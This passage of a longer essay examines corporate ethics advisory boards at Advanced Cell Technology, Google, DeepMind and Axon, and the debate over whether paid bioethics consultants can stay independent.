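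West had reason to exaggerate, because critics had accused him of using the board for show. But he said his colleagues thought him silly to put up with the delay, since no law required an ethics committee. Several board members also told Brian that the company had changed or postponed research at their request. The company probably did wait for the board, though nobody can say for how long.

He said he waited because he and the members expected Congress to hold hearings, demand the minutes and question the members under oath. They wanted to be able to defend every decision. The board had no power to delay the research, but it could tell West what would look bad to a Senate committee, and he believed he would have to appear before one.

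In their 2002 article, the members also described a scientist who changed a project involving "one of his most vigorous cell lines" after he asked for their advice. This comes closer to showing a consequence than most accounts of these boards do, because it identifies a decision and suggests that the scientist gave something up. But the story rests on an article the members wrote to defend themselves. Brian cites no other source for it, and the company's chief scientific officer and a former chief executive both refused to take part in her research.

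### Glenn McGee's resignation

The members wrote that article because of McGee, who had resigned in a letter dated October 30, 2000. He posted the letter on an online bioethics forum on July 13, 2001, the day after Weiss's story appeared.

The cause was the company's cloning of a gaur, an endangered wild ox from Asia. The calf died within two days of its birth. According to The Daily Pennsylvanian's *Bioethics professor loses his job, only to find his philosophy* (2001), a reporter asked McGee what he thought of an unnamed company that was cloning a gaur. He answered that the company had gone too far, and then found out that he advised it.

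McGee explained his resignation to a Senate subcommittee on August 1, 2001, in testimony printed in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Stem Cells, 2001* (2002). He said the company had not told its ethics board, or the public, about all of its ethically relevant work. He also said it was pursuing patents too aggressively, which he feared would slow other researchers and divert public money into licence fees. He suggested that 30 to 50% of federal funding for stem cell research might go to small companies this way, but he gave no basis for the figure.

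He supported the research, including the use of cloned embryos, and had advised the British government on its policy. He did not accuse his colleagues of corruption. In his opening statement he said he was not worried that companies were buying ethicists, although Brian summarises him as arguing that the company paid members to approve its research. He told The Daily Pennsylvanian that the money was "piddly" and that being close to the action was a reward in itself.

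McGee worried about how companies used their boards. He thought ethicists who had joined to study the research were turning into lobbyists and publicists for it. Their articles and statements protected the company, because other ethicists did not like to attack their peers. He wanted boards to hold open meetings, name their members and disclose their affiliations. He also thought they should have proper funding, know about every experiment that might raise ethical questions, and discuss the research with other bioethicists before it began. They should speak in public only about matters they had debated.

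The other members were furious. In their 2002 article, they pointed out that McGee had never attended a meeting or taken part in their discussions of therapeutic cloning, so he had no first-hand knowledge of how the board worked. They had spent their time on human eggs and embryos, which raised much harder questions than an ox did, and they were highly satisfied with how the company had treated them. They denied that their fees biased them, that the company kept important matters from them, or that it ignored their advice. Some believed McGee had damaged their reputations for his own benefit. According to Brian, neither McGee nor West made it clear to the Senate that McGee had not attended any meetings.

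That omission matters less than it seems. The board first met two months before McGee resigned, so he cannot have missed many meetings. The members also said he served on the board for nine months, although the dates in his testimony put it at about fourteen. For most of that time, the board held no meetings where he could have asked what else the company was doing.

West's testimony largely supports McGee about the gaur. He said that Green had known about the animal cloning, but he admitted that the company had not discussed it with every board member, "and that was wrong". He apologised to McGee. He explained that he considered it humane to clone an endangered animal, and it had not occurred to him that the board would urgently need to know. Yet he later told Brian that he had wanted the board to watch the company's work and catch mistakes he could not foresee. The board could only do that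 if it saw projects he considered harmless, such as the gaur cloning.

If Green did know, he was partly responsible for the failure, since he could have told the others. The company's silence about an animal experiment also does not show that it hid its work on human embryos. McGee's charge that the board had become a public relations device is plausible, but he had not watched the members at work, and the egg donation rules are evidence against it. The members' satisfaction does not refute the charge, because they could not judge how much the company had kept from them.

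McGee said in August 2001 that the company had not responded to people's concerns about it. According to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Editor's Move Sparks Backlash* (2012), he became president for ethics in December 2011 at Celltex, a Texas company involved in selling unproven stem cell treatments. Many bioethicists criticised him because he was still editing the American Journal of Bioethics. This damaged his standing as a critic of the industry, though it doesn't affect whether Advanced Cell Technology should have told him about the gaur.

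### The 2006 hearing

Advanced Cell Technology caused further controversy in November 2001, when it claimed to have produced the first cloned human embryo. Critics called the experiment a failure, and three editors resigned from the editorial board of the journal that had published it. Green testified to the Senate beside West that December and said the ethics board had endorsed the research after careful consideration.

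On August 23, 2006, the company's scientists reported in *Nature* that they had grown stem cells from single cells of human embryos. Fertility clinics already removed one cell from an eight-cell embryo to test for inherited diseases, and the embryo could still develop into a healthy baby. The company wanted to grow stem cells from a cell removed in the same way, without destroying the embryo. This could have made the work eligible for federal money.

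No embryo in the experiment had both produced a line of stem cells and survived. The scientists took 16 embryos apart to obtain 91 cells, destroying all 16, and grew two lines of stem cells from those cells. Robert Lanza, who led the study, said that in separate tests embryos that lost only one cell continued to develop, and that the company froze them. The *Nature* paper made clear that the 16 embryos had not survived, but the company's press release said that its approach "does not harm embryos". *Nature* issued a similar release. The company's share price rose and then fell back.

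Green had also spoken to the press, and the Washington Post quoted him as saying one could honestly describe the stem cell line as coming from an embryo "that was in no way harmed or destroyed". On September 6, Senator Arlen Specter put him under oath and asked him to explain. The exchange appears in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Recent Controversies in Stem Cell Research* (2006).

Green called the quotation "an elliptical remark taken out of context". He said he had been speaking conditionally, about what one could say if scientists later used the method to produce a cell line. He had read the paper and knew what had happened to the embryos. But he had no recording of the interview, which was by telephone. He believed the journalist was in the room, though nobody asked the journalist to speak.

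Specter had fought for years to get federal money for stem cell research, and he said that false claims made the money much harder to get. Green blamed the controversy on opponents of the research, but Specter replied that its supporters had done the damage. He told Green that people looked to him, as a prominent ethicist, for an accurate account of what was going on, and he did not accept Green's explanation.

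One of the board's members later gave Brian a different account of what had gone wrong. The board had approved the research, but the company then publicised it without going back to the board. The member thought the board's greatest error was never insisting on checking press releases, and that this was why the company got into trouble every time.

The proposal is sensible, but it might not have prevented this mistake. The member blamed *Nature*'s press office, although the company's own release had given the same false impression. Green, who would presumably have helped check the release, told the Senate that the company's wording was accurate because the approach did not require anyone to destroy more embryos. A reviewer who wanted the research to succeed could easily have read the release just as generously and approved it.

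Green also testified at the hearing that the board had not held a formal meeting for over a year. Lanza said that the new cells had been growing for more than eight months, so the board must have approved the experiment either at a meeting well before it was finished or informally. Green did not say which. An IRB had also approved the experiment, as Massachusetts law required.

Members gave Brian examples of research that the company had stopped or delayed for them, all from the board's early years, when West was in charge and still sent them plans to review. Under later managers, the members usually saw a study only once it was finished. Brian concludes that the board had become closer to a decoupled board, which exists on paper but is cut off from the decisions it is meant to inform. The board's rules had not changed, and its members still believed that the company would stop an experiment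 if they asked.

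## Why did technology companies' ethics panels break up?

Advanced Cell Technology's ethics board lost its influence slowly, but the best-known panels at technology companies ended more abruptly. Google dissolved a council after a dispute over who sat on it. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, closed a health panel when its health work moved to another part of Google. At Axon, which sells Tasers and body cameras to police forces, most of the ethics board resigned after the company announced a product without properly consulting them. Only Axon's board broke up because the company had bypassed its advice, although critics often cite all three cases as proof that companies ignore their ethicists.

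### Google's nine-day council

*An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*, by Google's head of global affairs (Walker, 2019), announced the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council on March 26, 2019. Its eight members were to consider hard questions under the AI Principles, an ethical charter Google published the year before. Walker gave face recognition and fairness in machine learning as examples. *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to outcry* (Piper, 2019) added military uses of AI and the technology's value to authoritarian states. The council was to meet four times in 2019, starting in April, and Google planned to publish a summary of the discussions. Walker did not offer the members any power over Google's decisions or promise that the company would respond to their advice.

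Most members of Google's panel were academics, including the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti and the philosopher Luciano Floridi. Google had also chosen Dyan Gibbens, who ran a drone company, and Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank.

Thousands of Google employees called for James's removal in an open letter, describing her views as "vocally anti-trans, anti-LGBTQ, and anti-immigrant", according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to employee criticism*. AFP's *Google disbands artificial intelligence ethics board* (2019) reported that the choice of Gibbens revived concerns about military work. Google's staff had protested in 2018 against a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage. Acquisti resigned within a week of the announcement, saying the council was not the "right forum" for such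 questions, Mobile World Live reported.

Google ended the council on April 4, nine days after announcing it. In a note added to Walker's post, Google said the council could not work as the company had wanted "in the current environment". The note does not mention James or the letter.

There was a case for including James, since Google had said it wanted diverse perspectives and many Americans share her politics. The employees replied, in effect, that some views should disqualify a person from advising on fairness. Google picked all eight members itself and published their names before anyone had a chance to settle this argument, so its staff could object only in public. Google would have angered its staff by keeping James or conservatives by removing her. It dissolved the panel instead, and so lost the other members' advice as well.

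Secrecy protected SmithKline Beecham's board from disputes over its members, but it also prevented outsiders from judging the board. Google's council shows how badly a company can handle appointments, but it provides almost no evidence of whether advice works, because Google closed it before its members had advised on anything.

### DeepMind's two boards and its bid for independence

DeepMind's founders tried to secure some control over their technology before they sold the company. When Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, The Information reported that Google had agreed to set up an ethics board as part of the deal. Neither company published the names of the board's members or any advice they gave.

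In 2019, The Economist's magazine 1843 reported that DeepMind's founders had obtained a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement. It was supposed to give the ethics board control of any artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities) that the company built. If the report was right, the board had far more authority on paper than Geron's or Advanced Cell Technology's. But that authority covered a technology that DeepMind did not yet have. Outsiders could not tell whether the board was doing anything in the meantime, and nobody has identified a decision that it changed.

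DeepMind's health panel was much more visible. In 2015 the Royal Free, a London hospital trust, agreed to share about 1.6 million patients' records with DeepMind, which was building an app called Streams to alert doctors to acute kidney injury. DeepMind appointed a panel of independent reviewers in 2016, under the former member of parliament Julian Huppert. They were unpaid and had no veto, but they had a budget for their own investigations and published annual reports in 2017 and 2018. Like Geron's board, they were appointed after the most controversial step, in this case the agreement to share records. In July 2017, Britain's data protection regulator ruled that the Royal Free had broken the law in how it shared them.

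In its 2018 report, the panel asked what would happen if Alphabet, Google's parent company, told DeepMind's health team to break its promises. Five months later, DeepMind announced that the Streams team would join a new division, Google Health, and that the panel would close. DeepMind said a panel designed for a British health unit was unlikely to suit a global one.

That explanation is plausible, and there is no good evidence that DeepMind wanted to punish its reviewers. SmithKline Beecham's board had also ended in a reorganisation. But the timing was bad for patients, because DeepMind's reorganisation removed the independent panel and also started a dispute over their data in which the panel would have been especially useful. DeepMind had promised never to connect the data to Google's accounts or services, and privacy campaigners saw the reorganisation as a betrayal. DeepMind replied that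 the hospitals still controlled the data.

DeepMind's leaders wanted stronger protection for the whole company. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that they had spent years negotiating with Google for a separate legal structure of the kind nonprofits use, arguing that a single corporation should not control such powerful AI. Google ended the talks, and DeepMind told its staff that spring. A review body made up mostly of senior Google executives would oversee the ethics of DeepMind's work instead. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI research group.

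DeepMind probably had its best chance of independence in 2014, when the founders could still refuse to sell. After the sale, it depended on Google's money, and Google had little reason to give up control of a laboratory it had paid for. Even a nonprofit structure might not have secured DeepMind's independence, as OpenAI's board crisis in 2023 suggested.

### How Axon's board worked

Axon's board lasted four years and published much of its advice, some of which the company followed. It therefore provides much better evidence than Google's council about what such a body can do.

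Axon, formerly called Taser International, set up its ethics board in 2018 to advise on AI and other policing technology. The board did not formally approve products. By June 2019 it had eleven members, including lawyers, technologists and people with police backgrounds, according to the *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019). Axon chose the first members, who then suggested others. The Policing Project, a centre at New York University School of Law, provided the staff. Its director, Barry Friedman, was a member and later chaired the board.

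Axon's board also began with a dispute over its membership. In April 2018, a coalition that included the ACLU and the NAACP told the board in a letter that some products, above all real-time face recognition on body cameras, were unethical regardless of safeguards. It also said that an ethics process would not be legitimate unless it centred on people from heavily policed communities. Axon had invited people from civil liberties and racial justice groups to join, but most declined, some because they would have had to sign non-disclosure agreements.

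Axon's board survived the quarrel over its members. It printed the critics' letter in its first report, admitted that its membership was not as diverse as it should be, and kept recruiting. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had signed the letter, but its director of surveillance litigation was on the board by 2022. Such a quarrel therefore need not destroy a panel, although Axon's critics were mostly outsiders, whereas Google faced objections from its own employees.

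Axon also made the board written promises. The most important was to let the board discuss the pros and cons of any technology with substantial ethical risks that the company was considering. In return, members had to keep unreleased products confidential. Axon's briefings took up much of the early meetings, and members once learned about a product shortly before they had to discuss it. After they complained, Axon sent materials in advance and scheduled meetings around its development plans.

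### The face recognition pledge

The board spent much of its first year on face recognition, particularly face matching, in which software identifies a person by comparing their face with a database. It considered three fairly sympathetic uses of face matching on body cameras: identifying drivers who had forgotten their licences, finding missing people whose families had registered them, and spotting people on a short "most wanted" list. Each was harder to justify than it looked. In the first case, for instance, members did not know how often police took drivers to the station just to identify them.

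In June 2019, the board concluded that face recognition was not reliable enough to justify its use on body cameras. The software performed worse on people of colour than on white people, and worse on women than on men. The board wanted far greater accuracy, and equal accuracy across such groups, before it would reconsider. It also said that no jurisdiction should adopt face recognition without an open, democratic process, and asked Axon to commit to not developing any face matching products.

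Rick Smith, Axon's founder and chief executive, promised less than that. According to Complex's *Taser Company Axon Isn't Down With Cops Using Facial Recognition Tech*, he said Axon would not be "commercializing face matching products on our body cameras at this time". This left the company free to continue its research and reverse the decision later. The Policing Project's *Axon AI Ethics Board* describes the pledge more generously, as an agreement not to proceed with developing such products given the state of the technology.

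It is also unclear how much Axon gave up. The company had told the board that none of its staff were working on adding face matching to a product, so the pledge did not cancel a project. Axon might also have held back without a board. Its closest competitor, Motorola Solutions, held back from using face recognition on body cameras to identify people proactively, citing its own ethical principles.

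Still, the board probably influenced Axon's pledge. Axon made it a year before Amazon, Microsoft and IBM restricted their sales of face recognition to police, so it was not simply following them. Smith said publicly that he was acting in line with the board's recommendation. Axon was also the largest American maker of body cameras, so it gave up a feature that its customers might well have paid for. The pledge was limited, but it lasted for more than six years.

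Members later listed other effects in the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022). Axon withdrew a new software tool for collecting data from social media. This is a clearer sign of influence than the pledge because the tool already existed. Axon also promoted laws to control licence plate readers, cameras that record passing cars. It had announced its own readers before the board reported on them, and the board responded with 15 recommendations, according to the Policing Project's *Reports of the Axon Ai Ethics Board*. Axon went ahead with the product but changed how it deployed it, as The Record's *Axon still wants to put Taser drones in your kid's school* reported in January 2023. The members acknowledged that Axon had rejected some of their other advice.

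### The vote on Taser drones

In 2021, Axon told the board that it planned to make a Taser that police could attach to a drone or robot. A Taser fires barbed probes that deliver an electric shock, and the model then on sale reached no more than 25 feet. Officers facing an armed person beyond that range often use a gun. The drone-mounted Taser, which Axon called ION, might let officers avoid killing the person without endangering themselves.

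*Axon's Project ION* (Friedman, Abd-Almageed and colleagues, 2023) describes how the board spent the next year. Several members ruled out using the drones against protesters or on the border. The board decided to consider a pilot only for the most persuasive use, as a substitute for guns when getting close would endanger officers. Members then designed the safest pilot they could. Local legislators would have to authorise it. A human operator would decide on each shot, and the Taser would not fire until a supervisor had confirmed that the use was within the rules. Police would publish a report on each use, and Axon could disable the weapon if a department misused it.

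Members also wanted to know whether Tasers reduce violence by the police, and Axon paid for a review of the research. Only three studies gave much evidence about cause and effect. In Chicago, the police used force 10% more often after they received Tasers and did not use their guns any less, although incidents declined after Axon changed its training materials. In Britain, officers used force 23% more often on shifts with Taser-equipped colleagues, but more aggressive officers may have been the first to volunteer for Taser training. In Las Vegas, officers chose Tasers over more serious force, but this was a training exercise where nobody was in danger.

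In May 2022, the board voted eight to four against the pilot, even with every safeguard in place. The four supporters pointed out that American police shoot and kill more than 1,000 people a year. They thought the safeguards reduced the risks enough to justify a trial in a few cities.

The majority did not trust police departments to follow the rules. Departments often fail to enforce their own policies on Tasers, and officers who break them rarely pay damages themselves. The United States has about 18,000 police agencies, which vary widely in quality, and officers fired by one often find work at another. If the pilot succeeded, Axon could sell the drones to departments much worse than the carefully chosen ones in the trial. Competitors might also copy the idea without the safeguards.

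The majority's case was stronger against selling the drones widely than against testing them. A small trial could have helped show whether the drones would replace guns or just add to the total force used, which the three studies had left open. But the board could not have made Axon keep the trial small or stop if the results were bad, and Axon had a commercial interest in expanding.

### The announcement and the resignations

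When a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, on May 24, 2022, the board had not yet explained its vote to Axon. An Axon employee then warned Friedman that the company was going ahead with Taser drones, and the board had about 48 hours to respond, according to Security Magazine, which cited the news site Protocol. In The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones*, Friedman said he had "begged" Smith not to announce the plan without consulting the board.

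On June 2, 2022, Axon announced that it wanted to install drones in schools and other public places, where remote operators could use them against mass shooters. *The CEO behind Taser proposed installing shock-drones to stop school shootings* (Barrett, 2022) describes drones kept in ceiling modules that would look like smoke detectors. An operator could launch a drone after a teacher pressed a panic button, and cameras in the school would help the operator find the gunman.

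The board had talked briefly about school shootings but had never evaluated this use or designed safeguards for it. It had warned Axon for years against constant, real-time surveillance, which the new plan seemed to require. Members also doubted that the drones would work. Mass shooters often wear body armour, which makes Tasers less effective. Drones also cannot open classroom doors, so Axon suggested cutting holes in them.

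In Smith's defence, Axon disclosed in its press release, which UAS Vision reproduced, that a majority of the board had voted to advise against police use of such drones, and asked the board to consider giving further guidance. Smith had also described a similar system in his 2019 book, so the idea was not new. He told the Associated Press that he was "catastrophically disappointed" in the police at Uvalde, who had waited more than an hour before confronting the gunman. In a later statement, he said he had wanted to start a public conversation.

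None of this explains why Axon could not wait. It did not expect to have a complete system until 2024, so a few more weeks of discussion would have done little harm. "What's the emergency?" Friedman asked in an interview in MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*. Axon's promise to the board applied while the company was still considering a risky technology, so Axon could not have defended itself by saying that it had only started development and had not launched a product. Two days' notice of an announcement did not give the board a serious opportunity to discuss the technology.

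Nine members, most of Axon's ethics board, resigned on June 6, and the board disbanded soon afterwards. Friedman and colleagues put its size at 12 members, while the Policing Project's *Axon Ethics Board Members Resign Over Company's Plan to Build Taser-Equipped Drones* (2022) put it at 13.

In their statement, the members said they had joined knowing that they were "advisory only", and had stayed when Axon previously rejected their advice. This time they resigned, objecting to the surveillance, the use of recent shootings to promote a product, and the company's failure to consult them. Mecole Jordan-McBride, a community organiser in Chicago, resigned even though she had voted for the police pilot. She told The Record that the school plan felt like "an emotional response that wasn't completely thought through".

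On June 5, after one board member told Reuters that nine were leaving, Smith announced that Axon was pausing the project. The threat of mass resignation, along with wider criticism, apparently stopped Axon when the board's vote had not. According to Government Fleet, Smith acknowledged that the company's passion for stopping mass shootings had "led us to move quickly". He also complained that members had left before Axon could hear or address their technical questions, though he had announced the project without waiting to hear the board's reasons for opposing it.

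### What lasted at Axon

Axon remained interested in armed drones after the pause. At an Axon conference in Las Vegas in January 2023, Smith announced partnerships with several drone companies. The company told The Record that Taser drones in schools were an idea rather than a product, and a long way off. Three months later, it said it was still exploring robots with "less-lethal" weapons as a longer-term possibility.

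In July 2023, Axon bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian maker of drones and small ground vehicles for police and military use. Some of Sky-Hero's machines could already produce a noise as loud as a semiautomatic rifle to distract a suspect. In 2024 Axon bought Fusus, whose camera-sharing network had been part of the school plan, and Dedrone, which detects and tracks other people's drones. These purchases gave Axon much of what it would need for the school project, but they do not show that it had resumed the project, since police use drones and shared cameras for many purposes.

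The Jubitz Family Foundation, which promotes nonviolence, submitted a shareholder proposal that Axon discontinue its armed drones. It argued that the 2022 announcement showed the company had failed to govern itself. Axon opposed the proposal. The company estimated that better handheld Tasers combined with drones and robots might prevent up to 72% of fatal police shootings, but it did not share its analysis when The Markup asked about it.

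In September 2023, Axon told The Markup that it had no Taser drone for sale. In its 2022 announcement, the company had promised a working prototype by 2023 and a complete system by 2024. The resignations may have caused some of this delay, but the drones faced obvious practical problems, and Smith later said that the original date was not a real launch schedule. The board deserves some credit for the pause, but it did not end the idea.

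Axon replaced the board in September 2022 with an Ethics and Equity Advisory Council of academics and community leaders. The company calls the council independent, but an Axon executive vice president leads it. It advises on a limited number of products each year. A year later, The Markup found no reports from the new council on Axon's website and no copy of its operating principles. The old board's reports were also gone from the site, though the Policing Project still published them.

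Axon's position on face recognition changed in December 2025, when it began testing the technology on police body cameras in Edmonton, Canada. The Edmonton Police Service's *Police begin Proof of Concept testing of Facial Recognition* (2025) described a limited trial with up to 50 officers and said that no other police force had tested Axon's version. The trial used two watch lists, although the old board had refused to endorse even a small "most wanted" list. According to an Associated Press report in Sentinel Colorado, one list contained 6,341 people whom police had flagged for reasons such as violence or escape risk, and the other contained 724 people with at least one serious criminal warrant.

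Smith called the trial "early-stage field research". He said that the technology had become much more accurate since 2019 and that Axon had continued to study it in the laboratory. Edmonton's police also limited the immediate risk, because officers would not know when the software had found a match and the results would be analysed later at the station. The board had objected partly to poor performance under real conditions, so Axon could reasonably say that it had to test the cameras under those conditions to find out whether they had improved.

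But the trial did not meet the conditions the board had set in 2019. Axon admitted that distance, lighting and camera angle could still reduce accuracy more for people with darker skin, and would not name the software's supplier. Friedman told the Associated Press that a pilot was "a great idea" in principle, but that Axon should publish its evaluations and that elected legislators should debate the technology first. Edmonton's police sent a privacy assessment to Alberta's privacy commissioner, as the province requires for such sensitive data. Her office received it on December 2, the day Axon and the police announced the trial, and officers began using the cameras the next day.

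## Can ethics advisers be independent of the company that picks and pays them?

Axon chose the first members of its ethics board, Google chose its entire council, and the biotechnology companies recruited their advisers in much the same way. In 2001 and 2002, bioethicists argued publicly, and sometimes bitterly, about whether advisers can judge a company freely when it picks and pays them. They argued mostly about money, though the companies' choice of members probably mattered more.

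### Watchdogs and show dogs

Carl Elliott, a University of Minnesota philosopher with a medical degree, was the best-known critic. In *Pharma Buys a Conscience* (2001), he complained that bioethicists had written for years about doctors' conflicts of interest while largely ignoring their own. Companies were by then paying them consulting fees, funding their university centres and putting them on advisory boards. Boyce (2001), in *And now, ethics for sale?*, reported that the biomedical industry had recently given bioethics centres at least $2 million, and that consulting payments ranged from $200 a day to contracts worth tens of thousands of dollars.

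Elliott wrote that ethics consultants "look like watchdogs but can be used like show dogs". A company that has consulted ethicists looks better to its critics whatever the ethicists advised, so it can gain from hiring even honest and demanding ones. Elliott's point fits Geron, which published its board's conditions, but not SmithKline Beecham, which kept its board quiet.

Elliott also argued that nobody can tell an ethics adviser's bought opinion from a sincere one. Thomas Donaldson of the Wharton School had compared ethics consultants to outside accountants, who take their clients' money but stay honest to protect their reputations. Elliott replied that outsiders can check an audit, but they can't check ethical advice the same way because ethicists disagree for respectable reasons and can change their minds. Rasmussen (2006), in *Bioethics Consultation for Pharmaceutical Corporations*, agrees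 that moral advice cannot be verified afterwards. But she thinks outright corruption is unlikely, because a favourable opinion is probably worth too little to a company to justify the risk of exposure.

Events soon weakened the comparison with accountants. Enron collapsed within months of Elliott's essay, after its auditor had approved misleading accounts. Congress responded in July 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which put a committee of independent directors, rather than managers, in charge of hiring, paying and overseeing a listed company's auditor. Congress had evidently decided that auditors' concern for their reputation was not enough, even though outsiders can check their work. The act is part of the background to *What is Wrong with "Ethics for Sale"?* (2007).

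Elliott, however, argues that it doesn't matter whether money changes an adviser's opinion. A policeman who takes money to overlook a speeding violation and then writes the ticket anyway has still taken a bribe. Judges draw salaries, but they would lose all credibility if corporate litigators paid them. But companies also pay lawyers, whom nobody expects to be neutral, so the analogy with judges works only if the public thinks the ethicist is neutral.

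Elliott pointed out that bioethicists who advised companies also taught students, sat on institutional review boards and commented in newspapers, usually without mentioning their clients. Senator Specter treated Ronald Green, the chairman of Advanced Cell Technology's ethics board, as something like a judge when he told him that people looked to him for an accurate account of the company's work. The argument that industry ties make bioethicists look untrustworthy is partly circular, however, because making it can itself create distrust. When Elliott made it again in 2005, the blog Bioethics Today replied that if people were wary of bioethicists' ties to industry, his own articles were almost certainly the reason.

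### Caplan's defence

Arthur Caplan, who ran the University of Pennsylvania's Center for Bioethics, thought bioethicists could manage these conflicts, much as newspapers stay balanced while selling advertising. He advised Pfizer, DuPont and Celera and passed the fees to his centre. He told Boyce that the main problem with corporate money in bioethics was that there was not enough of it. He also stressed that much of the most controversial science took place inside private companies, and that ethicists who refused to deal with those companies would never see it.

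Caplan had some evidence. His centre had taken money from deCODE genetics to study the ethics of the company's research in Iceland, and the centre's researchers said they were about to publish findings critical of deCODE. But a newspaper can afford to lose one of its many advertisers, and a university centre with a dozen sponsors is in a similar position. A company's own ethics board is not, because the company is its only sponsor.

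Both sides could cite the Hastings Center's experience. In 2000, its journal published a special issue that included sharp criticism of how companies sold antidepressants, and Eli Lilly, which made Prozac, withdrew its annual gift of $25,000, the centre's largest yearly corporate donation. The editors had published the articles despite Lilly's funding, which supports Caplan. Elliott described the opposing worry that if bioethicists have to choose between their scholarship and their funders often enough, they will eventually choose their funders.

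In 2002 the Center for Science in the Public Interest (CSPI), a consumer group, asked more than 125 bioethics organisations and journals to disclose and prevent conflicts of interest. It had found that only 2 of 53 journals published a rule requiring authors to disclose their ties, and that only one of 89 organisations, Caplan's centre, had a policy on outside funding on its website. CSPI also asked the organisations to decide which ties were unacceptable. Organisations that set out to "manage" conflicts tend to postpone that decision.

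### The task force's advice

In 2001, the two American professional societies for bioethics set up a task force on consulting for companies. Its ten members included Caplan and Laurie Zoloth, who had served on Geron's board. The task force published its conclusions in the Hastings Center Report as *Bioethics Consultation in the Private Sector* (Brody, Dubler and colleagues, 2002). The same issue carried the Advanced Cell Technology board's reply to Glenn McGee, who had resigned from that board in protest.

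Brody and colleagues assumed that bioethicists should encourage companies to seek their advice. They wanted consultants to identify and manage risks to their independence. They thought ethical advice deserves payment as much as any other expertise, and that rich companies should not receive free work. They also approved of bioethicists advertising their services. Brian notes that they raised many issues for consultants to consider but never called any activity unacceptable.

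The societies did not endorse the report. Youngner and Arnold (2002), in *Who Will Watch the Watchers?*, called its publication a "troubling moment" for the field and dismissed it as a how-to manual for a new guild. Elliott wrote in the London Review of Books that eight of the ten members had done the kind of consulting they were judging (Brian says seven). The members had also declined to follow the journal's conflict-of-interest policy, saying they "felt no need" to name their clients or disclose their earnings.

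That refusal damaged the task force's case more than anything in its recommendations. It asked readers to trust that consultants could manage conflicts of interest, but withheld the information they needed to judge how it had managed its own. Consulting experience was a fair qualification for serving on the task force, but it was also a reason to include more people who had never consulted.

Critics of paying advisers underrated the argument for it. The bioethicist Thomas Murray warned that people may dismiss free advice as unimportant, and a company may find advice easier to ignore if it paid nothing for it. But the boards' histories give this argument little support. SmithKline Beecham paid its advisers and flew them first class, and nobody has identified a research decision they changed. Advanced Cell Technology paid its advisers little or nothing, and apparently delayed its research for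 them. With so few boards, this shows only that paying advisers does not guarantee a company will listen to them.

### Two hundred dollars a day

Before they began work, the members of Advanced Cell Technology's ethics advisory board discussed money at length. They settled on the National Institutes of Health's rate for advisers, $200 a day plus travel. "If you can be bought for that, you're pretty cheap!" one of the paid members told Brian. Several members declined the fee, and those who accepted sometimes waited months for the company to pay.

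But every member had to accept embryo research in principle. One member said they had not wanted to argue about whether the company could use embryos at all, but did want cautious views on how many it should use. Members denied that there was a "litmus test". Another member compared the board to the committees that review animal experiments, and said someone who rejects all animal research could contribute nothing useful to those. Critics have often quoted Michael West's remark that, when assembling an ethics panel, "it all depends on who you pick".

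The members' reasoning is sensible within limits. A person who believes that destroying an embryo is killing a human being cannot help decide how many embryos an experiment needs. Shared belief also gave the board some of its influence, because scientists listened more readily to people who wanted the research to succeed. But such a board can only advise on how to do the research. When Green told the Senate that his board had endorsed therapeutic cloning after careful consideration, the endorsement carried less information than it seemed to, because an opponent of embryo research could not have joined the board.

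Advisers can favor the company that picks them without being corrupt. First Things' *The Best Bioethics That Money Can Buy* quotes Daniel Callahan, a founder of the Hastings Center, as saying that a company could shop around for "a group that will be congenial to what you are doing". Rasmussen calls this cherry picking and considers it more insidious than a conflict of interest. The company reads what bioethicists have published and approaches one who already agrees with it. The adviser then gives an honest opinion and may never learn why the company chose them.

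Rasmussen doubts that forcing companies to hire their opponents would help, since it might produce only constant disagreement. Axon's board is a partial counterexample. Its members included a lawyer from one of the company's public critics, but they designed safeguards for Taser drones together before they split over the pilot. They could do so because they disagreed about a particular product. A mixed board would probably have found it much harder to agree on the moral status of embryos, where neither side could compromise.

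### Beauchamp on bias

Tom Beauchamp defended his work for Eli Lilly in an interview for Brian's dissertation, about a decade after the main dispute. He said his critics assumed that money changes everything, "but the real problem is bias". He described himself as a purely objective consultant, but one biased to think favourably of Lilly. He also said that critics such as Elliott weakened their case by not admitting their own bias against drug companies.

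It is hard to see how Beauchamp could be both purely objective and biased, but he was right that fees are only one reason an adviser might favour a company. He and Robert Levine, Lilly's other outside adviser, had worked with its staff for more than ten years and had come to like them. But Beauchamp had formed those relationships because Lilly hired him, so his bias is hard to separate from the money. Elliott may well have been prejudiced against the industry, but the comparison with him fails in one respect, because Lilly had not appointed him to review its research.

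Zoloth thought the real temptation was honour and status rather than money. Brian summarises a survey that Mark Frankel ran for the American Association for the Advancement of Science, which fits this view. The 21 ethics consultants who replied charged $150 an hour on average, or between $200 and $1,000 a day. Their most common reason for doing the work was the intellectual challenge, and only two said that money was a significant factor. On average they rated their usefulness to the company at 8 out of 10, although a third did not know whether or how it had used their advice. People may understate their interest in money in a survey. But since so many did not know what became of their advice, the high ratings must have rested partly on something other than its effect, perhaps the pleasure of having been asked.

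A company also limits its advisers by choosing which questions to ask them. The sociologists Raymond de Vries and Charles Bosk observed that bioethicists do not answer questions that nobody asks them. They proposed that government agencies, foundations and companies pay into a common fund, so that no single sponsor could capture the researchers. This would make researchers less financially dependent on any one company and let them choose broader subjects. But it would not have revealed to SmithKline Beecham's advisers that the company was enforcing its patents on the hemochromatosis test.

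Brian concludes that critics who focus on fees and secrecy neglect other questions, such as whose expertise counts, whom the board members represent and what authority they have. She also notes that critics are seldom as suspicious of government commissions, where prestige and ideology can influence members too. Her interviews support her on fees, since the members of Advanced Cell Technology's board who declined the money seem to have agreed with the company as much as those who took it, but this does not show that small payments are harmless.

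### Gifts to doctors and a fictitious device

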